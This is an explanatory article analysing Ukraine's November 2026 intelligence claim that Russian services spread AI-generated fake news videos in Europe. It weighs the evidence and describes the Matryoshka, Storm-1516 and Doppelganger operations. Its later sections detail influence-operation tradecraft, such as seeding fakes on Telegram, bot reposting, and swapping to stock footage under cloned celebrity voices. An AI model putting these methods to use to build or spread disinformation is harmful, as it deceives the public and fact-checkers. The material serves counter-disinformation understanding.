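# Ukraine's claim that Russian intelligence uses AI-generated videos to destabilize Europe

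## What Ukraine's military intelligence said

On 19 November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service, the Defence Intelligence Directorate (HUR), accused its Russian counterparts of using artificial intelligence to destabilize the European Union. HUR said that Russia was publishing large numbers of AI-generated videos on social networks, and that the videos imitate news reports and carry false stories about European politicians and elections.

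Ukraine has fought a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and it relies on European governments for weapons and money. If European voters turn against the aid, or against the politicians who grant it, Russia's position in the war improves. This is why Ukraine's military intelligence service is interested in what Germans see online.

Researchers call this kind of effort an influence operation, a coordinated and usually disguised attempt to change what people in another country believe or do. The disguise separates it from open propaganda, such as a Russian ambassador defending the invasion on television, where viewers know whose opinion they are hearing. An influence operation might present the same argument in what looks like a report from a broadcaster they trust. Soviet intelligence officers called such work "active measures", a term that also covered forgeries and front organisations.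 OSW's *Capturing minds*, from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies, covers active measures in its first chapter, which includes a section on them as an intelligence threat. EU officials prefer the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", or FIMI. In the EU diplomatic service's yearly report, EEAS (2026), the EU's foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas wrote that such operations had hit more than 100 countries and nearly 200 organisations in the previous year. Her totals cover FIMI from every source, so they don't show Russia's share.

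Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, makes these operations cheaper. The Polish Institute of International Affairs explained in *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025) that the software automates content production, so a language model can generate plausible but false narratives that a person would otherwise have to write.

HUR did not specify which Russian intelligence service it meant. It used the Ukrainian word *spetssluzhby*, "special services", which covers all three of the main ones. The GRU belongs to the armed forces, the SVR is the civilian foreign intelligence service, and the FSB handles domestic security but also works abroad, especially in former Soviet states.

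### The text of 19 November

HUR published its statement on its website and on Telegram. In the title of the web version, it described AI as an instrument of "hybrid war", the usual term for hostile acts short of open combat, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. Ukrainian media relayed the text the same day. The fullest accounts are InternetUA's *ГУР* (2026), which reproduces a report from the news agency Interfax-Ukraine (ГУР is HUR in Ukrainian letters), and Trotsenko's article for the news site Korrespondent.net, *РФ розхитує Європу за допомогою штучного інтелекту* (2026). Trotsenko noted that HUR had earlier warned that Russia was setting up fake copies of HUR's website and social media pages. The origin of this statement checks out, since both accounts link to the same post on HUR's Telegram channel, and *ГУР* by the state news agency Ukrinform links to the directorate's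 official site.

HUR began by claiming that generative AI had become "one of the key tools" Russian intelligence services use for information operations meant to split societies and destabilize EU states, according to Ukrinform.

HUR then turned to Central Europe, where it said Russia had stepped up manipulation and disinformation about elections to give people a false picture of political processes. According to HUR, the mass publication of AI-generated videos on social networks served this purpose.

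HUR said the videos are made to look like the work of reputable media, whose logos and symbols they copy. It said generated "speakers" (the quotation marks are HUR's) voice narratives that suit the Kremlin, as well as lies about European politicians, their activities and the international situation. The phrase could mean synthetic presenters on screen or only synthetic voices over footage of real events. Trotsenko paraphrased it as "invented speakers", which is also ambiguous.

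HUR said the lies included accusations of indecent behaviour and crimes, as well as invented statements attributed to politicians, and were intended to discredit individual officials and political parties. It also said the Russian services had used similar methods during election campaigns in Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus, the region of Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan.

Germany is the only EU country that HUR singled out. HUR said Russia was manipulating historical memory by spreading calls to divide Germany again into western and eastern states, as in the Cold War. According to HUR, the aim was to deepen disagreements among Germans and create a false impression of rising tension in the country. Both of the fuller accounts describe this campaign separately from the AI videos, and neither links it to AI.

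HUR ended its statement with Moscow's aims, which InternetUA quoted as the "artificial creation and exploitation of trigger topics", the spread of hostility, internal conflict, and the discrediting of politicians who condemn Russia's "genocidal war", support Ukraine and put pressure on the aggressor. According to Trotsenko's report, HUR also said that Moscow wants to weaken EU unity and distract Europeans from external threats and the war. The statement is wartime communication as well as an intelligence assessment, and in the quoted passages HUR writes Russia with a lowercase first letter, a common gesture of contempt in wartime Ukrainian writing.

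### What HUR left out

Neither of the fuller accounts includes the name of an operation or election, a count of videos, or a link to an example. They also contain no technical evidence that AI produced the videos, and nothing that connects the videos to an office or officer in Moscow. According to the headline of *росія застосовує ШІ для дестабілізації ситуації у Європі* (2026), from UNN, another Ukrainian news agency, HUR "gave examples", but the fuller accounts contain only types of lie and the German campaign. HUR also gave no baseline for its assertion that election disinformation had increased, so readers cannot tell whether Russian activity rose or HUR was watching more closely.

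The German example was already public. Eleven weeks earlier, the Italian Digital Media Observatory's *#TimeToDivideGermany* (2026) had described 20 videos and fake press articles calling for a new division of the country, and attributed them to the operation that researchers call Matryoshka. HUR's most concrete example therefore does not show whether it had intelligence of its own, although outsiders can check it.

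HUR is sometimes more specific. According to ArmyInform's *At the Munich Security Conference, Russia plans a large-scale hybrid operation* (2026), HUR warned before the conference of 13 to 15 February 2026 of a Russian campaign of street protests and coordinated online activity around the event, and named Friedensbewegung ("Peace Movement") as one of the main participants. A warning that gives a date, a place and a participant can be checked against events, so it is more useful than a statement that Russia spreads false videos in Central Europe, which could hardly be wrong.

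Other official bodies have given more detail when making similar accusations. When Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), part of the National Security and Defense Council, wrote about AI-made videos aimed at Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, it cited more than 1,000 synthetic videos identified by the detection company Sensity AI, according to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*. In July 2024, American, Dutch and Canadian agencies went further and named Meliorator, software used to run networks of fictitious accounts, as Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Kremlin’s Information Warfare* recounts. Platforms and researchers could then look for traces of the software themselves.

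HUR may have told allied governments more than it told the public. In October 2026 it said it had informed partners about Russian plans for hybrid operations in EU and NATO countries (Kostenko, 2026, *Росія готує гібридні операції*). The public text of its November statement includes no supporting evidence, but if HUR gave partners a similar briefing on those claims, European security agencies could confirm parts of the statement from their own files.

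### HUR as a source

HUR fights in the war it reports on. On the morning of the statement, UNN also ran a story about HUR soldiers ambushing Russian troops in a forest near Kakhovka.

That position gives the directorate access that no fact-checker has. It can intercept messages, recruit people inside Russian institutions and break into their computers. If an officer in Moscow ordered a batch of fake news videos, HUR is one of the few organisations outside Russia that might hold a copy of the order. It would also have good reason not to publish the copy, since publishing an intercept reveals which channel is insecure. The lack of published proof is therefore only weak evidence against HUR's claim. But a service that had only read other people's research would produce the same text, with the same gaps.

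HUR also has much to gain if people believe the charge. Ukraine wants European weapons and EU membership, and a warning that Moscow is attacking European elections gives European voters a direct reason to care about the war. HUR's officials make this argument often. Its representative Andrii Cherniak spoke in July 2026 about Russian information operations in Europe and a campaign against Ukraine's European integration, according to UNN's *рф использует каждую информационную щель в Европе для влияния* (2026). Many Europeans oppose aid to Ukraine for reasons unrelated to Moscow, and warnings about Russian videos that make the same case may lead the public to treat these people as dupes.

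HUR made its claim on a tense day for Kyiv. According to UNN's headlines, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had just opened a summit in China, while US envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner were on their way to Berlin for talks with President Volodymyr Zelensky and European leaders. A reminder of Russia's aims in Germany was useful to Ukraine that morning, but no available evidence shows that HUR chose the date for that reason.

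Other Ukrainian agencies have made many similar statements, but they answer to the same state as HUR, so their agreement adds little. Ukrinform's *Russia exploits AI in circulating propaganda* reported that the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, a civilian body separate from HUR, had earlier accused Russia of using OpenAI's models to write fake news. The CCD regularly publishes such findings. Agreement from Brussels also needs checking, because the EEAS works with the CCD and can repeat findings that originated in Kyiv. EEAS and CCD's *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a joint analysis of Russian campaigns against Ukraine's accession to the EU, appeared in June.

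Assessments from intelligence services that collect their own information carry more weight, though their governments also back Ukraine. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarises a September 2026 New York Times report on American intelligence assessments of new Russian influence operations before the US midterm elections, with AI-generated disinformation among the methods. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia’s Information War Against the West* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, warned at the Doha Forum on 5 December that AI could amplify Russian disinformation. Her wording is much more cautious than HUR's "key tool". Jakub Kalenský, a deputy director at the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, comes closer to HUR's view. In an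 interview, The Geopost's *Kalenský urges caution* (2025), he called AI the main innovation in how Russia now spreads disinformation. None of these statements establishes whether a particular video in Central Europe came from a Russian service, which would require examining the videos and the accounts that posted them.

### Moscow's answer

The Russian government denies interfering in other countries' elections. Its officials usually call such accusations unfounded and complain that the accuser has offered no proof. When Germany summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025 over election disinformation and a cyberattack, the embassy dismissed the charges as baseless. Neither InternetUA nor Trotsenko reported that Russia or any European government had responded to HUR's statement.

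A denial should count for little, because influence operations depend on concealment and a state would deny running one whether or not it had. The complaint about missing proof deserves more weight, because it would be fair judging by the public text alone.

Russian intelligence also makes accusations. In *The Service of Foreign Propaganda*, the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, a Ukrainian organisation and so not neutral, reviewed the SVR's public warnings from 2025 about Ukraine and its European partners. It objected that the SVR named no individuals, gave no exact dates, presented no evidence and used phrases such as "according to available data". These are reasonable objections to any intelligence service's press release, and most of them apply to HUR's text of 19 November. HUR's text is better supported on one point, because the campaign about dividing Germany exists and people outside the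 Ukrainian government had documented it before HUR mentioned it.

### Five claims in one

HUR's accusation combines five claims that need different kinds of evidence. Some could be true even if others are false.

1. The videos pose as news. This is media impersonation: presenting false content as the work of a real news organisation by copying its logo, typography and format. It is the easiest claim to check, since the organisation knows whether it made the video.

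2. AI made them. Much depends on what "made" covers. In an AI voice-over, a computer model produces the speech while the pictures may be real. A deepfake shows a real person saying or doing what they did not. A forger can also paste a broadcaster's logo onto old footage with ordinary editing software and no AI at all. There is reason to keep AI's reputation apart from its actual use, because Russian-linked channels themselves boast of how effective it is, a habit that researchers at a British defence institute examined in RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*.

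3. They lie about politicians and elections across the EU. Fact-checkers can test each story for truth. The geographical part is harder to pin down, because HUR spoke of the EU in general, reported an increase only in Central Europe, and singled out Germany alone.

4. Russian intelligence is behind them. This is a question of attribution, the judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, of who made or ordered an operation. Russian content need not come from a Russian service. When the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, looked at AI-altered footage of false Russian advances at the front, it judged in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) that the footage appeared to be a grassroots effort by several military bloggers. Analysts often cannot get even as far as the country. In a report that the CCD summarised, they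 attributed about 30% of recorded incidents to Russia and left many others without an author, though they suspected Russian networks behind a substantial part of those, according to UNN's *Russia is increasing the scale of AI-powered attacks*.

5. They destabilize. In the sentence that Ukrinform quoted, HUR wrote of operations *aimed at* splitting societies and destabilizing states, which is a claim about intent. The headline of Trotsenko's article turned it into a result: Russia "is shaking" Europe. Analysts can infer intent from what the videos contain and whom they target. To show a result, they would need to know how many real people watched and whether any of them came to think or vote differently.

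## How fake news reports are built and spread

Outside researchers have gathered especially good evidence for HUR's claim that the videos pose as news. Most of it concerns Matryoshka, a pro-Russian influence operation that has published fake reports under real media logos since 2023. Some researchers call it Operation Overload or Storm-1679.

### What counts as media impersonation

Media impersonation works only if viewers believe the story came from the real organisation being imitated. Satirists also copy logos and layouts, but they need people to notice the joke. A partisan outlet may slant its coverage or even print falsehoods, but it does so under its own name, so readers who distrust it can discount the story. Someone who falls for a fake BBC report can't discount it this way, because they think it came from the BBC, which they trust.

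Cloning a website is a related method. The forger rebuilds a newspaper's whole site at a slightly different web address, fills it with false articles and posts links to them on social media. Matryoshka's operators mostly do without a site. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Finnish company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech, found that people watch the whole fake inside X or Telegram and never follow a link. Working without a site is cheaper and leaves no hosting company to complain to. Viewers also see only the newspaper's logo, with no wrong web address for a careful reader to spot.

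The forgers also imitate organisations outside the news media. Atanasova's team collected more than 150 videos from July 2023 to April 2024. Over 85% carried the logos of Western media, mostly French or German, and the rest used those of companies and other bodies. In the summer of 2026, one video presented a supposed survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in which most western Germans called reunification a mistake. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), Eurostat said it had produced neither the video nor the survey. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, has its own interest in the matter because the forgers often copy its logo too.

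Forgers sometimes start from a genuine report. In one case, they added a few false screenshots to a real DW clip about farmers' protests in Europe, so that the farmers seemed to be protesting against military support for Ukraine.

### Building one video

An early Matryoshka video carried the logo of BR24, the news service of Bavaria's public broadcaster. In the story, a Ukrainian refugee who worked at the Berlin Aquarium stole tropical fish, cooked and ate them, and went to hospital with food poisoning. The video included a photograph of the man with his face blurred. Atanasova and colleagues ran a reverse image search and found the picture on a Russian dating site, in the profile of someone who lives in Russia.

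The makers of fake news reports begin with a claim and often attach it to something true. French authorities faced more bedbug infestations in 2023, and the following April a series of fake French news reports predicted an epidemic at the Paris Olympics. The makers can also work fast. Within days of the US House of Representatives approving aid to Ukraine in April 2024, a fake New York Times video quoted a warning from Hamas that the weapons would end up with terrorists.

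They reuse other people's footage, usually old YouTube clips and stock video. A fake Euronews report claimed that a Ukrainian woman in Poland ran a beauty salon that exposed clients to mosquito bites to help them lose weight. The footage came from the Gdansk city police's YouTube channel and showed officers arresting a Polish woman in 2021.

The makers then add subtitles, royalty-free music and the broadcaster's branding, and keep the video under two minutes. In a few videos, they left the watermark of the free editing program Wibbitz on screen. They took more care with ten videos in the style of Le Figaro and the French radio station RFI, ending them with credits that name people who work in those newsrooms.

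More recent fakes contain more genuine footage. In February 2026, Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told the BBC's verification team that the makers open with a genuine clip of a real person, then switch part-way to stock footage while an AI voice-over continues the speech (Kizilov, 2026, *Russian propagandists generate AI videos to discredit Ukrainian Olympians*). Bulin, writing for the Ukrainian site Babel, relayed the BBC's example, a fake Euronews report that opened with a real press conference by Kirsty Coventry, the president of the International Olympic Committee.

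Odessa Journal's *Russia has launched a stream of video fakes to polarize Estonian society* (2026) describes a 47-second video that opens and closes with genuine clips from the Institute for the Study of War. The middle presents an invented story about European politicians planning terrorist attacks at home to blame Russia. A viewer who compared only the opening seconds with the institute's own videos would find a match.

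### From Telegram to the newsroom

The aquarium video circulated on Telegram, where most Matryoshka material first appears. Viginum, the French state agency that analyses foreign digital interference, recorded the timing of several fakes in *Matriochka* (2024). A false Der Spiegel report about a goalkeeper appeared on a Russian-language Telegram channel at 19:01 on 28 April 2024 and reached X at 12:30 on 30 April.

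The Telegram channels often presented such items as contributions "from a subscriber", which concealed their origin. Atanasova and colleagues found three channels that posted the same picture within one second of each other, about 15 seconds after it was first uploaded to Telegram. Three channel owners acting independently are very unlikely to have done that.

The operators split the work on X between two groups of accounts. Two or three "seeders" posted the fake within minutes of one another. After 30 to 45 minutes, two or three other accounts began replying to newsrooms, journalists and fact-checkers with the seeders' posts, asking them to verify the story. Viginum measured an average of 45 seconds between these replies, which continued for several hours and reached 50 to 150 targets in each round. The accounts usually swapped roles for the next fake. On 2 February 2024, for example, one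 account posted a film poster mocking President Zelensky, supposedly by DW. A few hours later, another account began sharing the poster in replies, sending 128 of them to more than 140 organisations.

Viginum concluded from the operators' mistakes that people probably ran the accounts by hand, although the rhythm looks automatic. The operators pasted in text meant for a different account, tagged the wrong person and contacted some targets twice in a row. One request went to a user called "lobs", whom they had probably confused with the French magazine Le Nouvel Obs.

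Many of the accounts existed before the campaign used them. Viginum found some whose display names still advertised WebMasterMarket, a company that sells X accounts. Others looked stolen. Atanasova's team found one that still showed a photograph of a teenager from Puerto Rico. Its posts in Spanish stopped in March 2014, and it became active again in November 2023 to promote a Matryoshka video.

By 2026, the standard format was a single post containing one sentence with the false claim, a long row of tagged newsrooms or fact-checkers, and the video, according to Maristany de las Casas (2026) in *An old dog with no new tricks*. One post tagged 16 media organisations. The operators also still use the older method of replying directly to posts by media and fact-checkers, according to Meyer (2026) in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, an overview from the Berlin research centre CeMAS.

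They also send emails from Gmail accounts, posing as worried citizens. The emails have subject lines such as "Please check" and link to the posts on Telegram and X. Atanasova and colleagues analysed 221 of these emails, which 20 organisations had received. InDaily's *‘Red flag’ over Russian operation targeting Australian media* (2024) reported a total of at least 71,000.

Accounts controlled by software, known as bots, repost the videos. In *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research organisation, identified two bot networks on X. One makes all its reposts within the same minute, and the other makes one repost a minute for hours.

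A journalist who receives the email may therefore also find the story on Telegram, X and several websites, posted by people who seem unconnected. The forgers also make fakes that appear to confirm one another. For instance, they paste a caricature onto a photograph of a real wall, then put the picture in a fake screenshot of Le Parisien so that the newspaper appears to have covered the graffiti. Atanasova's team calls this "content amalgamation". Fact-checkers then have to disprove both forgeries.

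### Why the operators contact fact-checkers

The operators send their forgeries to fact-checkers, the people best equipped to expose them, possibly to waste their time. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reported that staff at the Croatian site Faktograf took the first few emails for genuine questions, and that Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro complained about the minutes lost to each useless click. More time is lost when many newsrooms check the same fake. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and other media about roughly 50 videos and graffiti images, and much of this work duplicated what others had already done.

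The operators may also want publicity, even from corrections. In February 2024 a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the false stories. The sender expressed respect for the work and asked whether as many people as possible could see it. This is the most direct evidence of motive, although it comes from one sender. Atanasova's team charted the history of one fake and found that posting peaked as fact-checkers published their findings, then stopped. That could mean the operators had got the attention they wanted, but fact-checkers also tend to react when a story is most visible, so the timing is weak evidence.

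Viginum judged that the operators mainly wanted to discredit Western media and fact-checkers, and that reaching a large audience was a secondary goal. Some videos attack fact-checkers directly. A fake report in the style of the French paper 20 Minutes accused a journalist at the broadcaster France 24 of paying an artist for anti-Zelensky graffiti so that her team could blame Russia.

Maristany de las Casas of ISD suspects that the operators also want headlines that exaggerate their influence. Such coverage can unsettle the public and shows whoever funds the operation that it still matters.

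In 2024, Western audiences may not have been the main target. Viginum thought that the makers had originally produced the fakes for Russians, and that Matryoshka's operators reused them abroad with little effort. That explanation fits stories about greedy Ukrainian refugees, which also serve the Kremlin at home, but not the 2026 videos about candidates for German state parliaments, whom hardly any Russian viewer would recognise.

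The emails are now much less effective because SEE Check's fact-checkers recognise them quickly, warn one another and move on. The operators still tag newsrooms, which takes almost no effort.

### ISD's sample of 269 posts

In a study published on 4 September 2026, Maristany de las Casas reports that ISD's monitoring team collected 269 Matryoshka posts on X about Germany's September elections. The posts appeared on 21 different days between 24 June and 1 September.

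Maristany de las Casas says little about how the team found them, but ISD described its approach in the 2025 study. Analysts searched for stories, countries and organisations that Russian operations often target, then looked for signs that an account belonged to Matryoshka, including its creation date, stolen logos, AI voice-overs and contact with suspected bot networks. ISD advises combining these signs, since none is proof alone.

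This method limits what can be concluded from the 269 posts. They all come from X and concern German elections, although Matryoshka also posts on Bluesky and TikTok to a lesser extent. Analysts would have missed posts that X deleted early. If they identified accounts partly by their stolen logos and AI voices, they were less likely to include fakes without either, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common those features are in Russian disinformation as a whole. Some of the 269 posts may also repeat the same video, whereas CeMAS documented 141 distinct videos about the German elections between 30 June and 28 August.

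The sample is better evidence that the operators follow a weekly routine, since all the posts appeared from Monday to Friday. If the operators had chosen their 21 days at random from the 70 in that period, the chance of avoiding every weekend would have been about one in 5,700. DW's fact-checkers saw the same weekend pause in an archive kept by Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group that tracks Russian influence operations. The emails of 2023 and 2024 also arrived only on weekdays, and they stopped over the long Ascension Day weekend in May 2024.

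The posts appeared between 9:00 and 21:00 German time, and 61.2% of them between 15:00 and 18:59, often in bursts about eight minutes apart. None appeared on weekends. This looks like paid work, because people who post out of conviction don't usually stop every weekend. The hours are equally consistent with an office in Berlin or in Moscow, which is one hour ahead in summer.

The languages ISD found in the posts are hard to reconcile with a campaign to sway German voters. Of the 31 media outlets that the operators impersonated, 20 were German, yet only seven of the 269 posts were in German. Another 20 posts were in languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Korean, which leaves about 240 in English. A German who sees a German broadcaster reporting in English has an immediate reason to be suspicious. The Insider reported that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, noticed the same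 mismatch and described short English-language videos that copy the layout of well-known German media.

In 2023 and 2024, Matryoshka's operators often subtitled videos in the language of the outlet they were copying. They later shifted towards English, which ISD found accounted for 69% of posts in the first quarter of 2025 and 96% in the second. ISD suspected that the operators wanted to simplify production. English also suits the international newsrooms and fact-checkers they tag. Both explanations suggest that German voters were not the only intended audience, and perhaps not the main one.

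The operators also save effort by reusing stories from earlier campaigns in Hungary and Armenia with new names, and they don't always check the result. One post misspelled the name of a candidate from the party Die Linke and came with a video about a candidate from the Greens.

The best figure for the scale of the practice beyond Germany's elections comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. By late July 2026 it had identified 723 fake news reports imitating 134 media brands, with Der Spiegel and DW among the most copied. NewsGuard gives no starting date for the count, so the figure can't show how fast the output is growing.

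### How Storm-1516 and Doppelganger work

HUR did not name an operation, and some of what it described fits Storm-1516 as well as Matryoshka. These are separate operations with different methods, but people often confuse them. In September 2026, Eurovision News Spotlight, a fact-checking network of public broadcasters, gave Storm-1516 as another name for Matryoshka.

Matryoshka's fake reports rely on the credibility of a known broadcaster, while Storm-1516's usually feature an invented witness. Microsoft's analysts divided Storm-1516's process into three stages, according to a summary by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. First, a supposed whistle-blower or journalist makes an accusation in a video on a channel created for the purpose. Secretly controlled websites then report the accusation as news. Finally, pro-Russian officials, expatriates and influencers share it with their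 followers. Viginum studied 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025 and found deepfakes as well as staged videos, some with amateur actors.

The websites often pose as news organisations that don't exist. In August 2024 someone registered kbsf-tv.com, which sounds like the address of a local American television station. The site carried a false story about Kamala Harris and a 13-year-old in San Francisco in 2011, as listed in CORRECTIV's *Einflussoperation enttarnt* (2025). Because the station is invented, no real newsroom can issue a denial. But an unknown station has no reputation, so the forgers need other articles around the false one to make it look convincing. According to Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, they fill such sites with mass-produced AI text.

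The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reported that CORRECTIV had found more than 100 invented German-language sites before the federal election of February 2025. Recorded Future, a security company that calls the network CopyCop, later counted about 300 new sites for that year, 94 of them aimed at Germany (Apostol, 2025, *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025*). That total includes sites that impersonate real media as well as fictional outlets.

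Doppelganger is older and depends on cloned newspaper sites. Readers see an entire false article on what looks like a familiar site, but the operators have to keep registering web addresses and renting servers, which leaves a trail for investigators. *Inside Doppelganger* (Bernhard, Hock and Thust, 2024) traced part of the infrastructure to companies inside the EU.

Storm-1516 seems best suited to planting one serious scandal, because a convincing witness and a popular influencer can help it spread widely. Matryoshka's makers produce many low-effort stories and wait to see whether any catch on. HUR's description of videos with media logos and generated speakers fits Matryoshka more closely, but HUR's list of invented crimes and indecent behaviour could apply to either operation.

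### From 2022 to 2026

Researchers exposed the Doppelganger campaign in September 2022, seven months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. That December, Facebook's owner, Meta, linked it to Russian companies, and EU sanctions followed, according to Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog. Bernhard and colleagues found it still running in July 2024.

Matryoshka's earliest known emails date from August 2023. Viginum dated the operation's first known activity on X to 5 September 2023, when an account shared a fake Fox News report and asked various media to check it. According to Recorded Future (2024), the news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny exposed the operation in January 2024 and named it after Russian nesting dolls. CheckFirst and Viginum published their long reports in June 2024.

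The operation continued after it was exposed. CheckFirst's second report, *Operation Overload* (2024), described a shift towards the US presidential election, with fakes that included a story claiming Kamala Harris had a low IQ.

By their third report, in 2025, CheckFirst and Reset Tech had recorded more than 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes since September 2024, and the forgers had used the identities of over 180 people and institutions, according to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*. The researchers had found 230 pieces from July 2023 to June 2024, and then 587 in about eight months, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. This is nearly four times as many per month, although some of the increase may reflect a wider search.

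The operators had also expanded to Bluesky by early 2025, and they added TikTok in late May. Within five weeks, ISD found more than 60 Matryoshka accounts on TikTok, over half of which posed as Euronews staff. In the same quarter, the share of posts on X that impersonated media outlets rose from 50% to 70%, while the share that impersonated individual journalists or academics fell to 7%.

Euronews was a target again during the February 2026 Winter Olympics. At least five false clips with its graphics circulated on X and Telegram, according to Euronews' *Operation "Matroschka"* (2026). BBC Verify analysed 43 fakes from the same operation, many of which portrayed Ukrainian athletes and fans as aggressive or corrupt. The German election posts began in late June, and by early September ISD had seen the first posts about France's 2027 presidential election.

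## How much of the material is made with AI

Matryoshka's videos about Germany's September 2026 elections usually contain less AI than HUR's term "AI-generated" could suggest. Maristany de las Casas estimates that about 40% of them have an AI voice-over, and in the best-documented examples the person on screen is real. Some videos also have a face or an entire scene made with AI, but the clearest cases either target Ukrainians or come from YouTube channels fronted by invented experts.

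### Copied logos and borrowed footage

A forger can make a convincing fake news report without AI, using ordinary editing software to add a broadcaster's logo and subtitles that tell a false story to real footage. The fake Euronews report about mosquito treatments in a Polish beauty salon needed only these edits, since its pictures came from an old police video.

Fake newspaper covers need even less AI. They mix real newspaper elements with invented claims, and someone with a layout program could have made them twenty years ago. In the summer of 2026, according to NewsGuard, Matryoshka's operators circulated fake front pages of the German dailies Tagesspiegel and Handelsblatt on which Christopher Nolan, the director of *The Odyssey*, and several of the film's stars supposedly called for Germany to split in two again. On 1 September they published more covers, showing famous actors opposing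 Chancellor Friedrich Merz.

Some forgers now use image generators for still pictures. In August 2026 Detector Media documented AI-generated images of signs in Warsaw taxis that supposedly banned the Ukrainian language. Its summary for that week also included a purported BBC video report about a stolen pendant, which its analysts described only as fake, not as AI-generated.

A forger may also have used a language model to write or translate a caption, which leaves no visible trace. Any count of AI videos therefore covers only the use of AI that analysts can see or hear.

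### AI voices over real pictures

In one Matryoshka video, James Marsters, an American actor best known for *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, appears to join a campaign to divide Germany. The video combines real footage of him from his profile on Cameo, a website where celebrities sell short personal video messages, with a synthetic voice that makes the political argument. The voice warns that "Germans will be replaced by migrants" if the country stays whole, in what NewsGuard described as the monotone typical of AI narration.

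The operators had already used Marsters in a campaign against arming Ukraine, where ISD's analysts found the same manipulated Cameo video with the hashtag #NoWeaponsforZelensky. For Germany, the operators used him again to promote a different cause.

In a clip from 1 September 2026, the actress Sarah Jessica Parker seems to offer her used underwear to anyone who donates €100,000 to a campaign against Merz. Another clip in the disinformation campaign uses the former boxer Mike Tyson. Like the fake Euronews report with Kirsty Coventry, both clips cut from real footage, in this case from Cameo, to stock pictures while an imitated voice delivers the false message.

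The cut probably makes the forgers' work much easier. While Parker is on screen, viewers can compare her lips with the words, but once stock footage replaces her, the forgers need only a voice. Cameo messages are useful for this because the celebrity speaks directly to the camera, usually without other voices in the background, so the same few seconds can provide both the face and a sample of the voice.

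Voice cloning starts with a speech model that learns to turn text into natural-sounding speech from recordings of many people and transcripts of what they said. Another component converts a sample of one person's voice into a list of numbers that represent its pitch, timbre and accent. The speech model then generates speech from new text in a voice that matches those numbers. A short sample is enough because the model has already learned the general patterns of speech, so the sample only has to supply what is particular to the speaker.

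An ordinary AI voice-over works in much the same way, but with a voice the audience wouldn't recognise. Matryoshka's makers use both kinds, with some voices imitating public figures and others sounding like newsreaders. The EEAS found that Matryoshka and Storm-1516 both moved from generic to cloned voices in 2025, and it now considers synthetic audio a standard technique in video production.

The technique is not unique to Russian operations. In June 2026, people used AI to fake racist remarks by World Cup commentators, as fact-checkers reported in EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

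### Altered faces

To show a politician saying something false without cutting away, a forger has to change the face as well as the voice. One way is lip synchronisation. Engineers train a model on footage of many people talking so it can predict which mouth shapes go with which sounds. The forger supplies a real video and a new soundtrack, and the software redraws the mouth and chin in every frame to fit the sound and blends them into the original picture. The eyes, hair and room stay as the camera recorded them, which is why a good result looks natural.

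In face-swapping, an actor performs the speech, and software replaces the actor's face with a politician's while keeping the actor's expressions. The forger can control the gestures, but the actor's build, hair and posture must also plausibly match the politician's.

In the summer of 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread deepfake videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The videos drew roughly 130,000 views in two weeks. Gen-ai.news reports this in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), a summary of research by NewsGuard. The summary mentions lip synchronisation and face-swapping as widely available methods but doesn't specify which one the makers used.

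HUR accused Russia of inventing statements by European politicians, and the lawmaker videos show that pro-Kremlin channels circulate deepfakes of that sort. But those videos were apparently meant to weaken Ukrainian support for the war, so they are poor evidence about videos aimed at EU voters.

One fake report with DW's logo claimed that Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, had called East Germans "mentally deficient". A caption or a narrator can make such a false claim without a deepfake of Klöckner's face or voice.

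### Synthetic presenters and scenes

Text-to-video models can produce a scene that no camera recorded. To train most of them, engineers take real clips with written descriptions, add random noise until the picture disappears, and teach the model to remove the noise in small steps. An operator can then type a new description, and the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until it has produced a matching clip.

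A video model has to handle many frames together, or a man's jacket might change colour from one second to the next. Consistency gets harder as a clip gets longer, and commercial models still produce fairly short clips. Wan3.0, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, generates up to 30 seconds at a time. A forger who wants a two-minute video has to join several clips and keep the people and places recognisable from one to the next.

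A synthetic presenter is easier to make, because the background hardly changes and the figure only has to talk. The maker can generate an image of someone who doesn't exist, add a synthetic voice and animate the lips to match. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (2026) reported that researchers had found 47 YouTube channels with artificial presenters who discussed wars, geopolitics and German politics. Their videos had more than 7.5 million recorded views.

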